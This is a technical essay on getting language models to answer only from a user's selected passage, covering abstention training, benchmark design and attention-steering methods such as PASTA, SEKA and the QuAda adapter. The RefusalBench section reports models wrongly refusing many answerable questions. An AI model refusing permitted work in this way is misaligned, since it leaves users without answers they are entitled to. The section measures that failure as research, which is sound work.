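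The model could helpfully add that another reply discusses Altruria, as long as it doesn't answer from that reply. Keeping to the selection matters most when the user is checking a text. Someone who marks a contract clause and asks for the notice period needs to know if the clause doesn't give one, and a plausible "30 days" would hide the omission.

### Making "the selection doesn't say" a right answer

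A model is unlikely to learn to say that the selected text lacks the answer unless that is the correct response to some of its fine-tuning items. In *Mind the Quote*, Zhang and colleagues include a multiple-choice option saying that the available text doesn't address the question or isn't sufficient to answer it. Three of the paper's five multiple-choice examples include this option, but it is not the reference answer in any of them. In one of the three, the faulty neurotransmitter item, it looks like the best choice. The paper doesn't report how often the option is correct in the full dataset. If it almost never is, training would teach the model to avoid it.

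Two of the 14 request types for single passages deal with missing information more directly. In one, the user asks whether the selection contains a claim that comes from the unselected text, so the model should answer no. In the other, the model decides whether the selection supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

As the paper describes the first type, the claim always comes from outside the selection, so "no" is always right and a model could learn to say it without reading the passage. To prevent this, the data would need items that pair the same claim with a selection that contains it. Both types also specify what to look for. It is probably harder to notice that a passage lacks the answer while trying to answer an open question.

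The necessity check could also discard some useful items. If the chat never mentions the Federal Reserve's target, "the selection doesn't say" is still the right option after the selection is removed, and the item fails the check if a model picks it.

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) addressed a similar problem in reading comprehension by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. About a third of the questions in the new training set were unanswerable. Researchers later gave these questions to general language models, in one case instructing them to reply "Not in background" if the paragraph lacked the information.

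Crowd workers wrote the new questions to fit the paragraph's topic and made sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is what the treaty was called. The paragraph doesn't give its name, and the Act is the plausible wrong answer. When models answered an unanswerable question, they gave the planted answer about half the time.

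Unanswerable questions were much easier to detect when a program made them than when people wrote them. The best model had an F1 score of 67.6 on the handwritten questions, 83.0 when the program paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 when it swapped names, numbers and other words by rule. Pairing requests with randomly chosen selections might therefore teach a model only to recognise off-topic passages.

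Chats offer better material because neighbouring passages often discuss the same topic. For example, a user could select the passage on the European Central Bank and ask for the Bank of Japan's main policy tool. The selection contains a plausible wrong answer, key interest rates, and the right answer is in the unselected text. An item like this would detect both models that read the selection carelessly and models that look outside it.

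### Leaving out the support can teach recall

Leaving out the supporting text doesn't by itself teach a model to say that the answer is missing. In *RAFT*, short for retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, Tianjun Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about specialised collections of documents. Most training questions came with four distractors and one document that contained the answer, and the rest came with only distractors. The target answers included step-by-step reasoning and quoted evidence.

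RAFT training could work better when about 80% of the examples included the supporting document than when all of them did, although the best share ranged from 40% to 100% across datasets. On HotpotQA, the RAFT model scored 35.3%, compared with 4.4% for a model fine-tuned on the questions without any documents and then given documents at test time. Training on short answers without the reasoning and quotations reduced RAFT's score to 25.6%.

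But the target was still the real answer even when the supporting document was missing. If $q$ is the question, $c^-$ the distractors and $a$ the answer, training minimises

$$-\log P_\theta(a \mid q, c^-)$$

Since $c^-$ doesn't contain $a$, the model can reliably reduce this loss only by storing the answer in its weights. The researchers intended this, because remembering the contents of a known collection would help their model answer questions about it.

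The same examples would teach the wrong behaviour to a model that should answer only from a selection, because they reward it for answering from memory when the text doesn't contain the answer. Changing the target from $a$ to "the selection doesn't say" would teach the model not to do this, with the same inputs.

### Keeping answerable and unanswerable items in pairs

A model can also learn to abstain for the wrong reason. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* with pairs of contexts for the same question. One context contains the answer, and the other is mostly the same text with the key information replaced, removed or blurred.

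They trained models by reinforcement learning. With the insufficient context, a model scored +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. With the sufficient context, it scored +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. Suppose a model thinks that the context is sufficient with probability $s$, and that it would then answer correctly with probability $c$. Answering has an expected score of $sc - (1 - s)$ and abstaining has one of $1 - 2s$, so the model should answer when

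$$s > \frac{2}{3 + c}$$

If $c$ is 0.8, the threshold is about 53%. If training rewarded only correct answers, guessing would be worthwhile whenever it had any chance of being right. Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that such a reward may be one reason current models answer too readily.

To test whether the pairing mattered, they also trained models on mismatched data. In one version, all the answerable questions needed several facts and all the unanswerable ones needed only one. Another version reversed this. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's error rate on both kinds of question.

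| Training data | Several facts: answered without evidence | Several facts: abstained despite evidence | One fact: answered without evidence | One fact: abstained despite evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Answerable items need several facts, unanswerable need one | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| The reverse | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.1 |
| Both contexts for each question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 |

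With mismatched data, the model mostly learned which kind of question to answer, and relied much less on whether the evidence was there. The same could happen with selections if "the selection doesn't say" were the correct answer mainly for one type of request, such as the questions about whether a claim appears. A safer design would pair the same chat and request with two selections, only one of which contains the answer. The *Mind the Quote* pipeline could already produce such pairs.

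The proportion of answerable to unanswerable training items also matters. Both Llama models tested learned to answer every question, even when the context was insufficient, if they were trained only on answerable items. After training only on unanswerable items, no model could both answer correctly from sufficient context and abstain without it. An even mix worked about best for all three models in this experiment.

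### The conflict with general instruction following

Training a model to keep to a passage can make it worse at other requests, and general training can make it worse at keeping to a passage. *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects by training models in two stages.

They first trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on questions and summaries based on supplied passages, and then on general instructions. For the opposite order, they took Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA already trained on conversations, and trained it on the passage tasks. The faithfulness scores below measure how well the passage supports the models' summaries and full-sentence answers. GPT-4 rated how well the models followed general instructions.

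| Model | Stage | Faithfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | After passage training | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-7B | After further training on general instructions | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | Before passage training | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Vicuna-7B | After passage training | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Vicuna-7B | After training on a mixture of both | 0.80 | 0.75 |

General training tends to make answers longer, which gives a model more room to add unsupported material. But faithfulness also dropped substantially among answers no longer than the reference, so length doesn't fully explain the drop.

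Mixing the two kinds of data avoids most of the conflict. Wu, Zhang and colleagues improved on the mixture with a method called RESET. A model trained on the mixture writes several answers to each prompt, automatic judges score them, and the model trains further on the best ones. Training on just 2,000 carefully chosen examples raised faithfulness to 0.92 and instruction following to 0.77.

The passages in the question-answering data always contain the answer, so these experiments don't test whether a model can recognise an insufficient passage. For short answers, the faithfulness measure even penalises abstaining. Any phrase copied from the passages gets a full score, whether or not it is correct, while "I don't know" would normally score zero.

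The models are also old, and the conflict may be milder with newer models and less training. After the paired training described above, on about 4,000 items, Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 76.9 to 77.8. IFEval is narrower than GPT-4's ratings of open-ended answers, but the result is encouraging.

### How often current models go beyond the text

When the text lacks the answer, a model may make far fewer unsupported claims if the prompt tells it to stay within the text. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, asked two models three-part questions about subjects such as university admissions, with reference material that often covered only one or two parts. When the prompt didn't say how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. A short instruction to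 answer only from the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

The remaining errors were more subtle. When the material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, a model might answer that the required score is 6.5. The number comes from the text, but the answer adds the claim that all programmes require it. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as judge, flagged an added claim in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 17% and 19%. The study has only 30 cases, all written by one author, but any test that checks only for outside facts could easily miss these errors.

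Zhang, Peng and colleagues got much worse results, even though their prompt also told models to use only the context and to say "I don't know" if it was insufficient. They tested 39 open-weight models on 3,344 questions. For 35 of them, answering without enough evidence was clearly the more common error. Gemma 4 31B, one of the newer models, answered 23% of the time when it should have abstained, and abstained 7% of the time when it should have answered. The test didn't include the strongest proprietary models, which may do better.

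Llama 3.1 8B's results depend heavily on the test. It answered 49% of the insufficient questions in this benchmark, but 6% in Mohammadi's. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested a compressed version of the same model and two other small ones. When explicitly told to abstain, they answered at most 3% of questions whose evidence was missing.

The results probably differ mainly because of how much relevant text remained, although the prompts and answer formats also differed. Setiawan replaced all the supporting passages, while Zhang, Peng and colleagues removed only the key information. A user's selection could resemble either case. A passage on the right topic that lacks one detail is likely to cause more trouble than a passage about something else.

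Some of the unsupported answers were correct, which suggests that the models had learned them in training. In most model families, such answers became more common as the models got larger. A larger model may therefore seem more helpful while doing worse at this task, because it has learned more facts that it can use when the selected passages don't contain the answer.

Knowledge from training may also interfere when the passage does contain the answer. Gemma 4 31B answered 85% of one set of questions correctly when the contexts were accurate, but only 42% when they contradicted the real world. Remembered answers may not account for the whole drop, since they rarely explained the mistakes on Tighidet and colleagues' altered articles.

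More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that turning on step-by-step reasoning increased unsupported answers in 10 of 12 comparisons. For Qwen3.6-27B, the rate rose from 28% to 57%. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes one way this can happen, in which a model detects that information is missing but continues reasoning and gives a definite answer anyway. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

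Models can also be too cautious. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took questions that leading models could answer and introduced problems such as missing facts, ambiguity or contradictions. The best model with one document refused correctly 73.0% of the time, and the best with several documents did so 47.4% of the time. A refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason, so these figures understate how often the models detected a problem. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused on the single-document test, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. The models are from 2025 or earlier, but the result shows why a test needs both answerable and unanswerable questions.

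A passage that gives a false answer needs different treatment from one that gives no answer. Setiawan edited passages to support a wrong answer, for instance by changing a singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. Even when instructed to abstain, the models answered 41.6% of these questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the inserted name or detail. Setiawan counts every answer as a failure, which makes sense for a system meant to give true answers. But if a user selects that passage and asks who sang the song according to it, "Anne Archer" is the right answer. A model trained to abstain whenever a passage conflicts with its prior knowledge would wrongly abstain here.

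## Telling a model which words are selected without training it

Without training a model, developers can tell it which words the user selected by repeating the selected passage before the request, putting markers around it in the chat, or changing the attention calculation so that its tokens count for more. The first two methods change only the text, so they work with any model. The third needs access to the model's internal calculations, so for a proprietary model, only the company that runs it could use this method.

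### One chat in three forms

In the healthcare chat, the marked privacy passage runs from token 80 to token 115 (36 tokens), and the request to list the other concerns ends at token 179.

| Method | The chat | The request | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Unchanged | "Another significant issue is patient privacy … Ignoring the selected regions, compile a concise list …" | 36 |
| Markers | "… (start marker) Another significant issue … patient confidentiality. (end marker) Lastly …" | Unchanged | 2 or more |
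| Attention steering | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 |

A pair of markers adds two tokens if each marker is a single token in the model's vocabulary. A model that hasn't been trained to use markers usually has no such tokens, so its tokenizer processes each marker as ordinary text, which may take several tokens.

Repeating a longer selection adds more tokens. In the central bank chat, the two selected passages have 53 and 61 tokens, so repeating them adds 114 tokens to a chat and request that total about 240. Repeating a selected "it" adds only one token.

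Zhang and colleagues rate the overhead of markers as high because markers roughly double the tokens per conversation. This estimate probably counts the conversation twice, since the model has to read it again once the markers are in place; the markers themselves clearly don't add that many tokens. Chat systems normally store the keys and values of earlier tokens for reuse, but a marker before token 80 changes the input for every token after it. The model would have to recompute about 100 tokens here, and nearly all of them in a long chat with an early selection. A repeated passage comes at the end, so the stored keys and values stay valid.

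### Scores on the five tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested all three methods on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using PASTA for attention steering. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each untrained model got right. Guessing among four options would average 25%, and would usually score between about 21% and 29% on a task with 500 questions.

| Model and method | One passage | Several passages | Exclusion | Combination | Pronoun |
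|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, selection not given | 28.4 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 36.2 | 29.4 |
| Qwen, repetition | 83.2 | 67.8 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen, markers | 34.0 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| Qwen, PASTA | 32.3 | 29.6 | 24.0 | 38.2 | 27.1 |
| Llama, selection not given | 21.2 | 20.6 | 22.4 | 29.4 | 21.6 |
| Llama, repetition | 78.2 | 68.6 | 25.0 | 34.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama, markers | 30.0 | 24.2 | 21.0 | 31.0 | 29.6 |
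| Llama, PASTA | 29.0 | 15.8 | 21.6 | 22.6 | 22.4 |

In the rows labelled "selection not given", the model receives the chat and the request but no information about what the user marked, so its near-chance scores don't show that it disobeys. A model that chooses "the information is insufficient" is arguably behaving well, although the benchmark usually counts that answer as wrong.

Repetition is the only method that works well, and only on questions about one or several selected passages. Its low pronoun scores are unsurprising, because the copy doesn't show where the selected text appears in the chat. It is harder to explain why repetition barely improves the combination scores, since the copy and the whole chat together give the model all it needs. The copy may lead the model to answer from the selected text alone, or these small models may be bad at comparisons. The paper doesn't report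 which wrong options they chose.

Repetition had a similar effect on written answers, which GPT-4o-mini scored from 1 to 5. It raised Qwen's average on single passages from 2.5 to 4.3 but lowered its average on exclusion from 2.9 to 2.3. Llama's exclusion average also fell, from 2.8 to 2.3, although its multiple-choice score rose slightly.

### Why repeating a passage can defeat a request to leave it out

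Qwen's 15.2% on exclusion is too far below 25% to be bad luck. Something about the repeated passage leads it toward wrong answers.

The wording is one likely cause. In this method, the program pastes the copy directly before the request, apparently without labeling it as the selected region. The user's message then opens with a passage about privacy and continues "Ignoring the selected regions". People usually paste text into a message because they want the model to use it, so a model could easily misread the request.

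Repeating the passage also gives it more weight. If the original receives 10% of the attention in one head and the copy's tokens get the same scores, the two together receive 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. The copy is also right next to the request.

There is good evidence that models use repeated text more easily. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek with the whole prompt written twice. When the models didn't reason step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, its accuracy rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help.

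Leviathan and colleagues attribute the gain to reading order, since tokens in the second copy can draw on the entire first copy. That helps when the user wants the model to use the text, but could well hurt when the user wants the model to ignore it.

But more attention to a forbidden passage may not be what makes a model use it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to say a particular word. Where failures were most common, the forbidden word received about twice as much attention as "Do not", but its share of attention was almost the same whether the model failed (0.011) or succeeded (0.012).

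If the wording is the main problem, the program might fix much of it by putting a label such as "The user wants you to leave out the following passage" before the copy. Zhang and colleagues report no such test, so their result is stronger evidence against unlabelled repetition than against repetition in general.

### Markers that the prompt explains

The poor marker scores may have a similar cause. The markers in *Mind the Quote* contain the word "emphasize", but the requests refer to "the quotation" or "the selected regions", and the paper doesn't mention any instruction that connects the two. In exclusion tasks, the marker also contradicts the request, because it marks for emphasis the text that the model should ignore. A neutral marker such as "selected passage 1" would suit both requests to use the text and requests to ignore it.

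Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025), in *SelfElicit*, got better results with markers that were explained in the prompt. Their method selects sentences using the model's own attention. The model generates one token, and a program measures how much attention each sentence received in the later half of the layers, then puts markers around every sentence that scored at least half as high as the top one. The prompt tells the model that the markers show important evidence and that it should read carefully.

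Marking particular sentences raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact-match score on HotpotQA from 58.9% to 68.5%. Marking the whole context raised it only to 60.7%, so most of the gain came from singling out sentences. In *Mind the Quote*, a version of the same model scored 30.0% with markers on single passages.

The two tests differ, though, in whether the answer depends on the markers. In *Mind the Quote* it does, so a model that doesn't understand the markers can only guess. On HotpotQA, the markers only help the model find the answer.

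Older results on markers are mixed. *It Is Not About What You Say* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) tested nine models of up to 13 billion parameters on reading comprehension. Adding a few marker tokens worked better than attention steering and raised accuracy by up to 36%. But the study marked the whole context, the whole question or both, so the markers didn't select anything within the text.

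Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, found that marking important text with asterisks could make a model perform worse. When asterisks surrounded an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON 19% of the time, down from 60% without them. But asterisks around the most informative sentence of a biography raised the model's accuracy in identifying the person's occupation from 87.4% to 90.6%.

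### Changing the attention weights

Attention steering leaves the text alone and uses the recorded positions directly. In the notation used earlier, token $i$ gives token $j$ an attention weight of $\alpha_{ij}$. Let $G$ be the set of token positions inside the selected passages. PASTA, the method from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, reduces the weight of everything outside $G$ in certain heads:

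$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{1}{C_i} \times \begin{cases} \alpha_{ij} & \text{if } j \in G \\ c\,\alpha_{ij} & \text{if } j \notin G \end{cases}$$

The constant $c$ is 0.01, and $C_i$ makes the new weights sum to one. If the selected passage had 5% of a head's attention, its share becomes 0.05/(0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95), or 84%.

Such a large change in every head would do damage, so PASTA first looks for heads where it helps. Zhang, Singh and colleagues steered each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, and kept the heads that ranked highly on all four. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so the search takes about four million runs, but it only has to be done once per model. Steering the chosen heads raised LLaMA-7B's average score across the four tasks from 67.3 to 95.5, or to 85.9 when the heads were chosen without using the task being tested.

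The setup may partly explain the much weaker results in *Mind the Quote*. Zhang and colleagues reused 25 heads that the earlier work had selected for producing JSON, and those heads may do something quite different in Qwen or Llama-3.1. Twenty-five is also fewer than the 50 to 100 steered heads that worked best for LLaMA-7B in the 2023 experiments.

Another possible reason is that the request lies outside the selected passage, so PASTA reduces its weight too. If the request had 20% of a head's attention in the example above, its share would fall to about 3%. This might help explain why PASTA lowered the average score for written answers about single passages from 2.5 to 1.7 for Qwen and from 2.3 to 1.8 for Llama.

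### Smaller changes in every head

Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, avoid the search for heads by making smaller changes everywhere. Their method, SpotLight, calculates the selected text's current share of attention, $\psi_i = \sum_{j \in G} \alpha_{ij}$. If this is below a target $\psi^*$, SpotLight raises the score of each selected token before the softmax:

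$$\text{score}'_{ij} = \text{score}_{ij} + \log\frac{\psi^*}{\psi_i} \quad \text{for } j \in G$$

If the target is 10% of attention and the selected tokens currently get 5%, SpotLight doubles their weights before the softmax rescales them, and their share becomes 0.10/1.05, or 9.5%. If their share is already above the target, SpotLight changes nothing.

Most of the tests emphasise instructions, but one emphasises the supporting facts for HotpotQA questions, which is closer to a user's selection. Emphasising these facts raised exact-match accuracy from 43% to 49% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 54% to 59% for Llama-3.1-8B. Very high targets made the output incoherent. Venkateswaran and Contractor leave the effect of emphasising unimportant or misleading text to future work, though a user selecting passages might well do this.

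InstABoost, from Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, is simpler still. It adds the same constant $B$ to the score of every emphasised token in every head:

$$\text{score}'_{ij} = \text{score}_{ij} + B \quad \text{for } j \in G$$

This multiplies each emphasised token's weight by $e^B$ before rescaling. If $e^B$ is 5, a share of 5% becomes 0.25/1.20, or about 21%.

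Guardieiro and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B. The emphasised text was always an instruction. On tasks about adopting a persona, success rose from 86.0% with the instruction alone to 92.5% when it was emphasised. On question answering, success stayed at 62.5%.

When a model was told to sound sad and asked to define art, a strong SpotLight setting made it express sadness without giving a definition. Putting too much weight on one part of the prompt can make the model neglect the rest. If that part is a selected passage, the model could neglect the request, or the related text that a combination task needs.

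### Changing the keys

PASTA and SpotLight both need the full table of attention weights. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention save memory by never storing that table, so they don't work with these methods. SEKA, from Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, instead changes the key vectors of the selected tokens before the model calculates any attention:

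$$k'_j = k_j + gPk_j \quad \text{for } j \in G$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of the key that seems to indicate relevance, and $g$ sets how much to amplify it. To find $P$, Li and colleagues compared the keys of the same words when the prompt contained a relevant question and when it contained an irrelevant one. Amplifying that part of the key changes the score by $g\,q_i \cdot Pk_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, so the boost depends on token $i$'s query $q_i$, whereas InstABoost adds the same amount whatever the query. The full method uses two such matrices with separate strengths and averages their effects.

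Li and colleagues tested SEKA on five Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. One of the tests, CounterFact, is fairly close to answering from a selection. The prompt gives an old fact and a new one, for example that Kevin Garnett used to be a basketball player but is now a baseball player. The researchers emphasise the new fact and check whether the model assigns it a higher probability than the old one. Qwen3-8B did so in 39% of cases without steering, 56% with asterisks around the new fact, 93% with PASTA and 99% with SEKA.

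SEKA added 0.03 seconds per prompt and almost no memory, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds. But SEKA doesn't always beat simple markers. When identifying people's occupations, Qwen3-14B scored 90.9% with asterisks and 90.3% with SEKA.

*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) refines the idea by removing directions that relevant and irrelevant text share and setting a separate steering strength for each attention head. An optional version also changes the value vectors. PRISM-Δ matched or beat the best earlier method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and test, though often by a small margin. On the occupation task, Qwen3-4B scored 79.8% without steering, 90.9% with SEKA and 92.4% with PRISM-Δ. Both methods made the generated text more repetitive, but the increase with PRISM-Δ was only about half that with SEKA.

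### Steering away from a passage

Neither SEKA nor PRISM-Δ tests exclusion. In their benchmarks, the researchers mark text the model should use or an instruction it should follow, so the goal is nearly always to give the marked text more weight. Researchers could easily use CounterFact to test exclusion by marking the old fact and asking the model to ignore it.

In principle, these methods could also reduce attention to an excluded passage. A negative $B$ in InstABoost would lower the passage's weight, and PASTA could treat everything except that passage as selected. With $c$ at 0.01, an excluded passage that had 5% of a head's attention would keep about 0.05%. A negative $g$ would be the natural choice for SEKA and PRISM-Δ, but its effect is less predictable. Ge and colleagues used a negative value to emphasise text for Gemma3-12B on one task, and they note that SEKA showed the same pattern.

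These formulas use only the positions of the marked text, so something else has to determine from the request whether to reverse the effect.

*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes SPAE, a method meant to stop models from giving in to users who push for a wrong answer. In a first call, the model quotes the parts of the prompt that put pressure on it and the parts that contain relevant information. In a second call, it answers the original prompt while the program lowers the weight of the pressuring parts and raises the weight of the relevant ones.

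Adapting this to marked passages should be fairly easy. The user's marks would replace the quotations, and the first call would only have to determine whether the request means "use" or "ignore". SPAE also steers while the model reads the prompt, so less information from an excluded passage would reach later tokens, though some still could.

### Larger and newer models

Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B came out in 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading models, so their scores are a poor guide to how much repetition or markers would help now. In the SelfElicit and SpotLight experiments, larger models from the same period were better at finding the evidence without help and gained less from emphasis. SelfElicit's markers added 9.6 points on HotpotQA for the 8-billion-parameter Llama but 4.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version. SpotLight added 6 points for the smallest Qwen model and 2 for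 the 72-billion-parameter one.

A larger model should better understand a labelled copy of the selected words, or a marker whose meaning is explained, but the chat program still has to tell it what the user selected.

The repetition experiments by Leviathan and colleagues included leading models of early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models reasoned step by step, as is now common, repeating the prompt made little difference, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. A model that reasons first might also identify a pasted passage as the one to leave out, but these experiments had no exclusion task. Running the 500 multiple-choice exclusion questions on a current model, with labelled copies and with explained markers, would test this cheaply, without access to the model's weights.

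## Training a model to read the selection

In *Mind the Quote*, none of the untrained methods for showing a model the selection worked on exclusion, combination or pronoun tasks. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained an adapter called QuAda (Quotation Adapter) on their 23,000 items. An adapter is a small set of new weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. QuAda takes the positions of the selected passages as a separate input and uses them in the attention calculation, so the chat text doesn't change.

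### What QuAda changes

QuAda adds two small networks, $E_q$ and $E_v$, to every attention head, and training adjusts only these. The model receives the chat, the start and end positions of the selected passages, $\mathcal{R}$, and the position $s_q$ where the request begins.

$E_q$ changes queries. For each token $i$ in the request or the answer, it takes the head's query $q_i$ and produces another vector, $b_i = E_q(q_i)$. The head adds this vector to the query only when it compares token $i$ with a selected token:

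$$\text{score}_{ij} = \left(q_i + \mathbb{1}_{j \in \mathcal{R}}\, b_i\right) \cdot k_j$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{j \in \mathcal{R}}$ is 1 if token $j$ is selected and 0 if it isn't, and the formula leaves out the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The score of a selected token changes by $b_i \cdot k_j$, which can be positive or negative. Because $q_i$ comes from the request or the answer, a head can learn to raise these scores for "summarise this" and lower them for "summarise the rest". With PASTA or InstABoost, the developer has to choose in advance whether to raise or lower them.

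$E_v$ changes the values of the selected tokens:

$$\tilde{v}_j = v_j + \mathbb{1}_{j \in \mathcal{R}}\, E_v(v_j)$$

A request token that attends to a selected token therefore receives different information than it would in the original model, even if the attention weights are the same.

Tokens before the request keep their original queries. The model has normally processed them before the user selects anything, and new queries would change their vectors and so the stored keys and values in every later layer. It would then have to process much of the chat again. Changing the values of selected tokens is cheap by comparison, because $E_v$ needs only the stored $v_j$. (The value formula doesn't restrict which tokens read the changed values. The saving depends on only the request and the answer reading them, so presumably that is how it works.)

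The drawback is that text after an excluded passage keeps whatever information it took from that passage. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found this effect in stored keys and values.

When the user selects nothing, both changes vanish and the model behaves exactly like the original. This is an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, which can make a model worse at following general instructions. With a selection, the adapter changes the calculation in every head, so the model's general abilities could change too, although Zhang and colleagues write that keeping the original weights fixed leaves its inherent capabilities unaffected. They had GPT-4o-mini rate the fluency of the answers and describe the ratings as very good, but they give no figures and report no general benchmark.

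### A small example

Suppose a head's vectors have two numbers each, and we ignore the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A request token with the query (1, 1) attends to two earlier tokens, which both have the key (1, 0). Each scores 1, so each gets half the attention. The selected token's value is (3, 0) and the other token's is (1, 0), so the head's output is their average, (2, 0).

If the user wants to use the selection, $E_q$ might produce (2, 0). This raises the selected token's score from 1 to 3 and its weight to 0.88. If the user wants to leave it out, $E_q$ might produce (−2, 0), which lowers the score to −1 and the weight to 0.12. Suppose $E_v$ adds (0, 1) to the selected token's value in both cases, making it (3, 1).

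| Version | Weight of the selected token | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | (2, 0) |
| Value change only | 0.50 | (2, 0.50) |
| Both changes, request to use the selection | 0.88 | (2.76, 0.88) |
| Both changes, request to leave it out | 0.12 | (1.24, 0.12) |

The second number is always zero in the original model, so here later layers can use it to measure how much of the head's attention went to selected text. In the second row, the head still attends to both tokens equally, but the output now shows that half of it came from the selection. A real head is unlikely to have a spare number for this, so training has to produce a change that later layers can detect and that preserves enough of the original content.

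### How big the adapter is

Each of the two networks has one matrix that takes the head's vector to a middle layer of width $r$ and another that takes it back. With a head size $d$ of 128 and the default width of 256, that makes

$$4 \times 128 \times 256 = 131{,}072$$

weights per head. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 36 layers with 16 query heads each for the 3-billion-parameter model. That is 576 heads and about 75.5 million weights, which agrees with the 75 million that Zhang and colleagues report. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 query heads, according to *RefineKV* (2026), so its adapter should have about 134 million weights, close to the reported 130 million.

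These totals are only possible if every query head has its own $E_v$. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight query heads share each set of keys and values, and one $E_v$ per set would reduce the total to about 42 million. With its own $E_v$, each of the eight heads can read the same stored value in a different altered form.

At the default width of 256, the networks $E_q$ and $E_v$ appear to be twice as wide in the middle as at the ends. At that width, 75 million weights over 576 heads imply a head size of 128, which is also the size that *RefineKV* gives for Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Zhang and colleagues call the networks bottlenecks, meaning that they are narrower in the middle than at the ends, and write that $r$ is much smaller than $d$.

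The mislabelling has little practical effect, because the width hardly matters. A version with a width of 64, which really is a bottleneck and has about 19 million weights, did about as well:

| Width | One passage | Several passages | Exclusion | Combination | Pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 96.0 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| 128 | 94.8 | 94.2 | 93.6 | 80.4 | 90.0 |
| 256 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 92.8 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
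| 512 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 93.8 | 84.8 | 90.6 |

The figures are percentages of multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-3B got right. Zhang and colleagues justify the default width by saying it consistently matches and sometimes beats the others, although it has the lowest exclusion score of the four. With 500 questions per task, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Someone short of memory could reasonably use the smallest version.

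### Results on the five tasks

Zhang and colleagues also made trainable versions of repetition, markers and PASTA. Each table cell shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, followed by the average score from 1 to 5 that GPT-4o-mini gave the written answers.

| Model and task | Trained PASTA | Trained markers | Trained repetition | QuAda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one passage | 34.0 / 2.0 | 44.8 / 4.1 | 90.0 / 4.5 | 95.2 / 4.4 |
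| Qwen, several passages | 29.7 / 2.6 | 26.8 / 3.3 | 89.8 / 4.3 | 94.6 / 4.3 |
| Qwen, exclusion | 22.4 / 2.9 | 7.8 / 2.6 | 85.8 / 3.9 | 92.8 / 4.2 |
| Qwen, combination | 39.0 / 3.1 | 23.0 / 2.7 | 77.2 / 3.3 | 85.8 / 3.5 |
| Qwen, pronoun | 32.7 / 2.5 | 53.4 / 3.2 | 39.8 / 2.3 | 90.2 / 4.1 |
| Llama, one passage | 27.1 / 2.4 | 82.8 / 4.4 | 95.8 / 4.4 | 96.0 / 4.5 |
| Llama, several passages | 25.5 / 2.9 | 83.6 / 4.3 | 93.8 / 4.3 | 98.2 / 4.4 |
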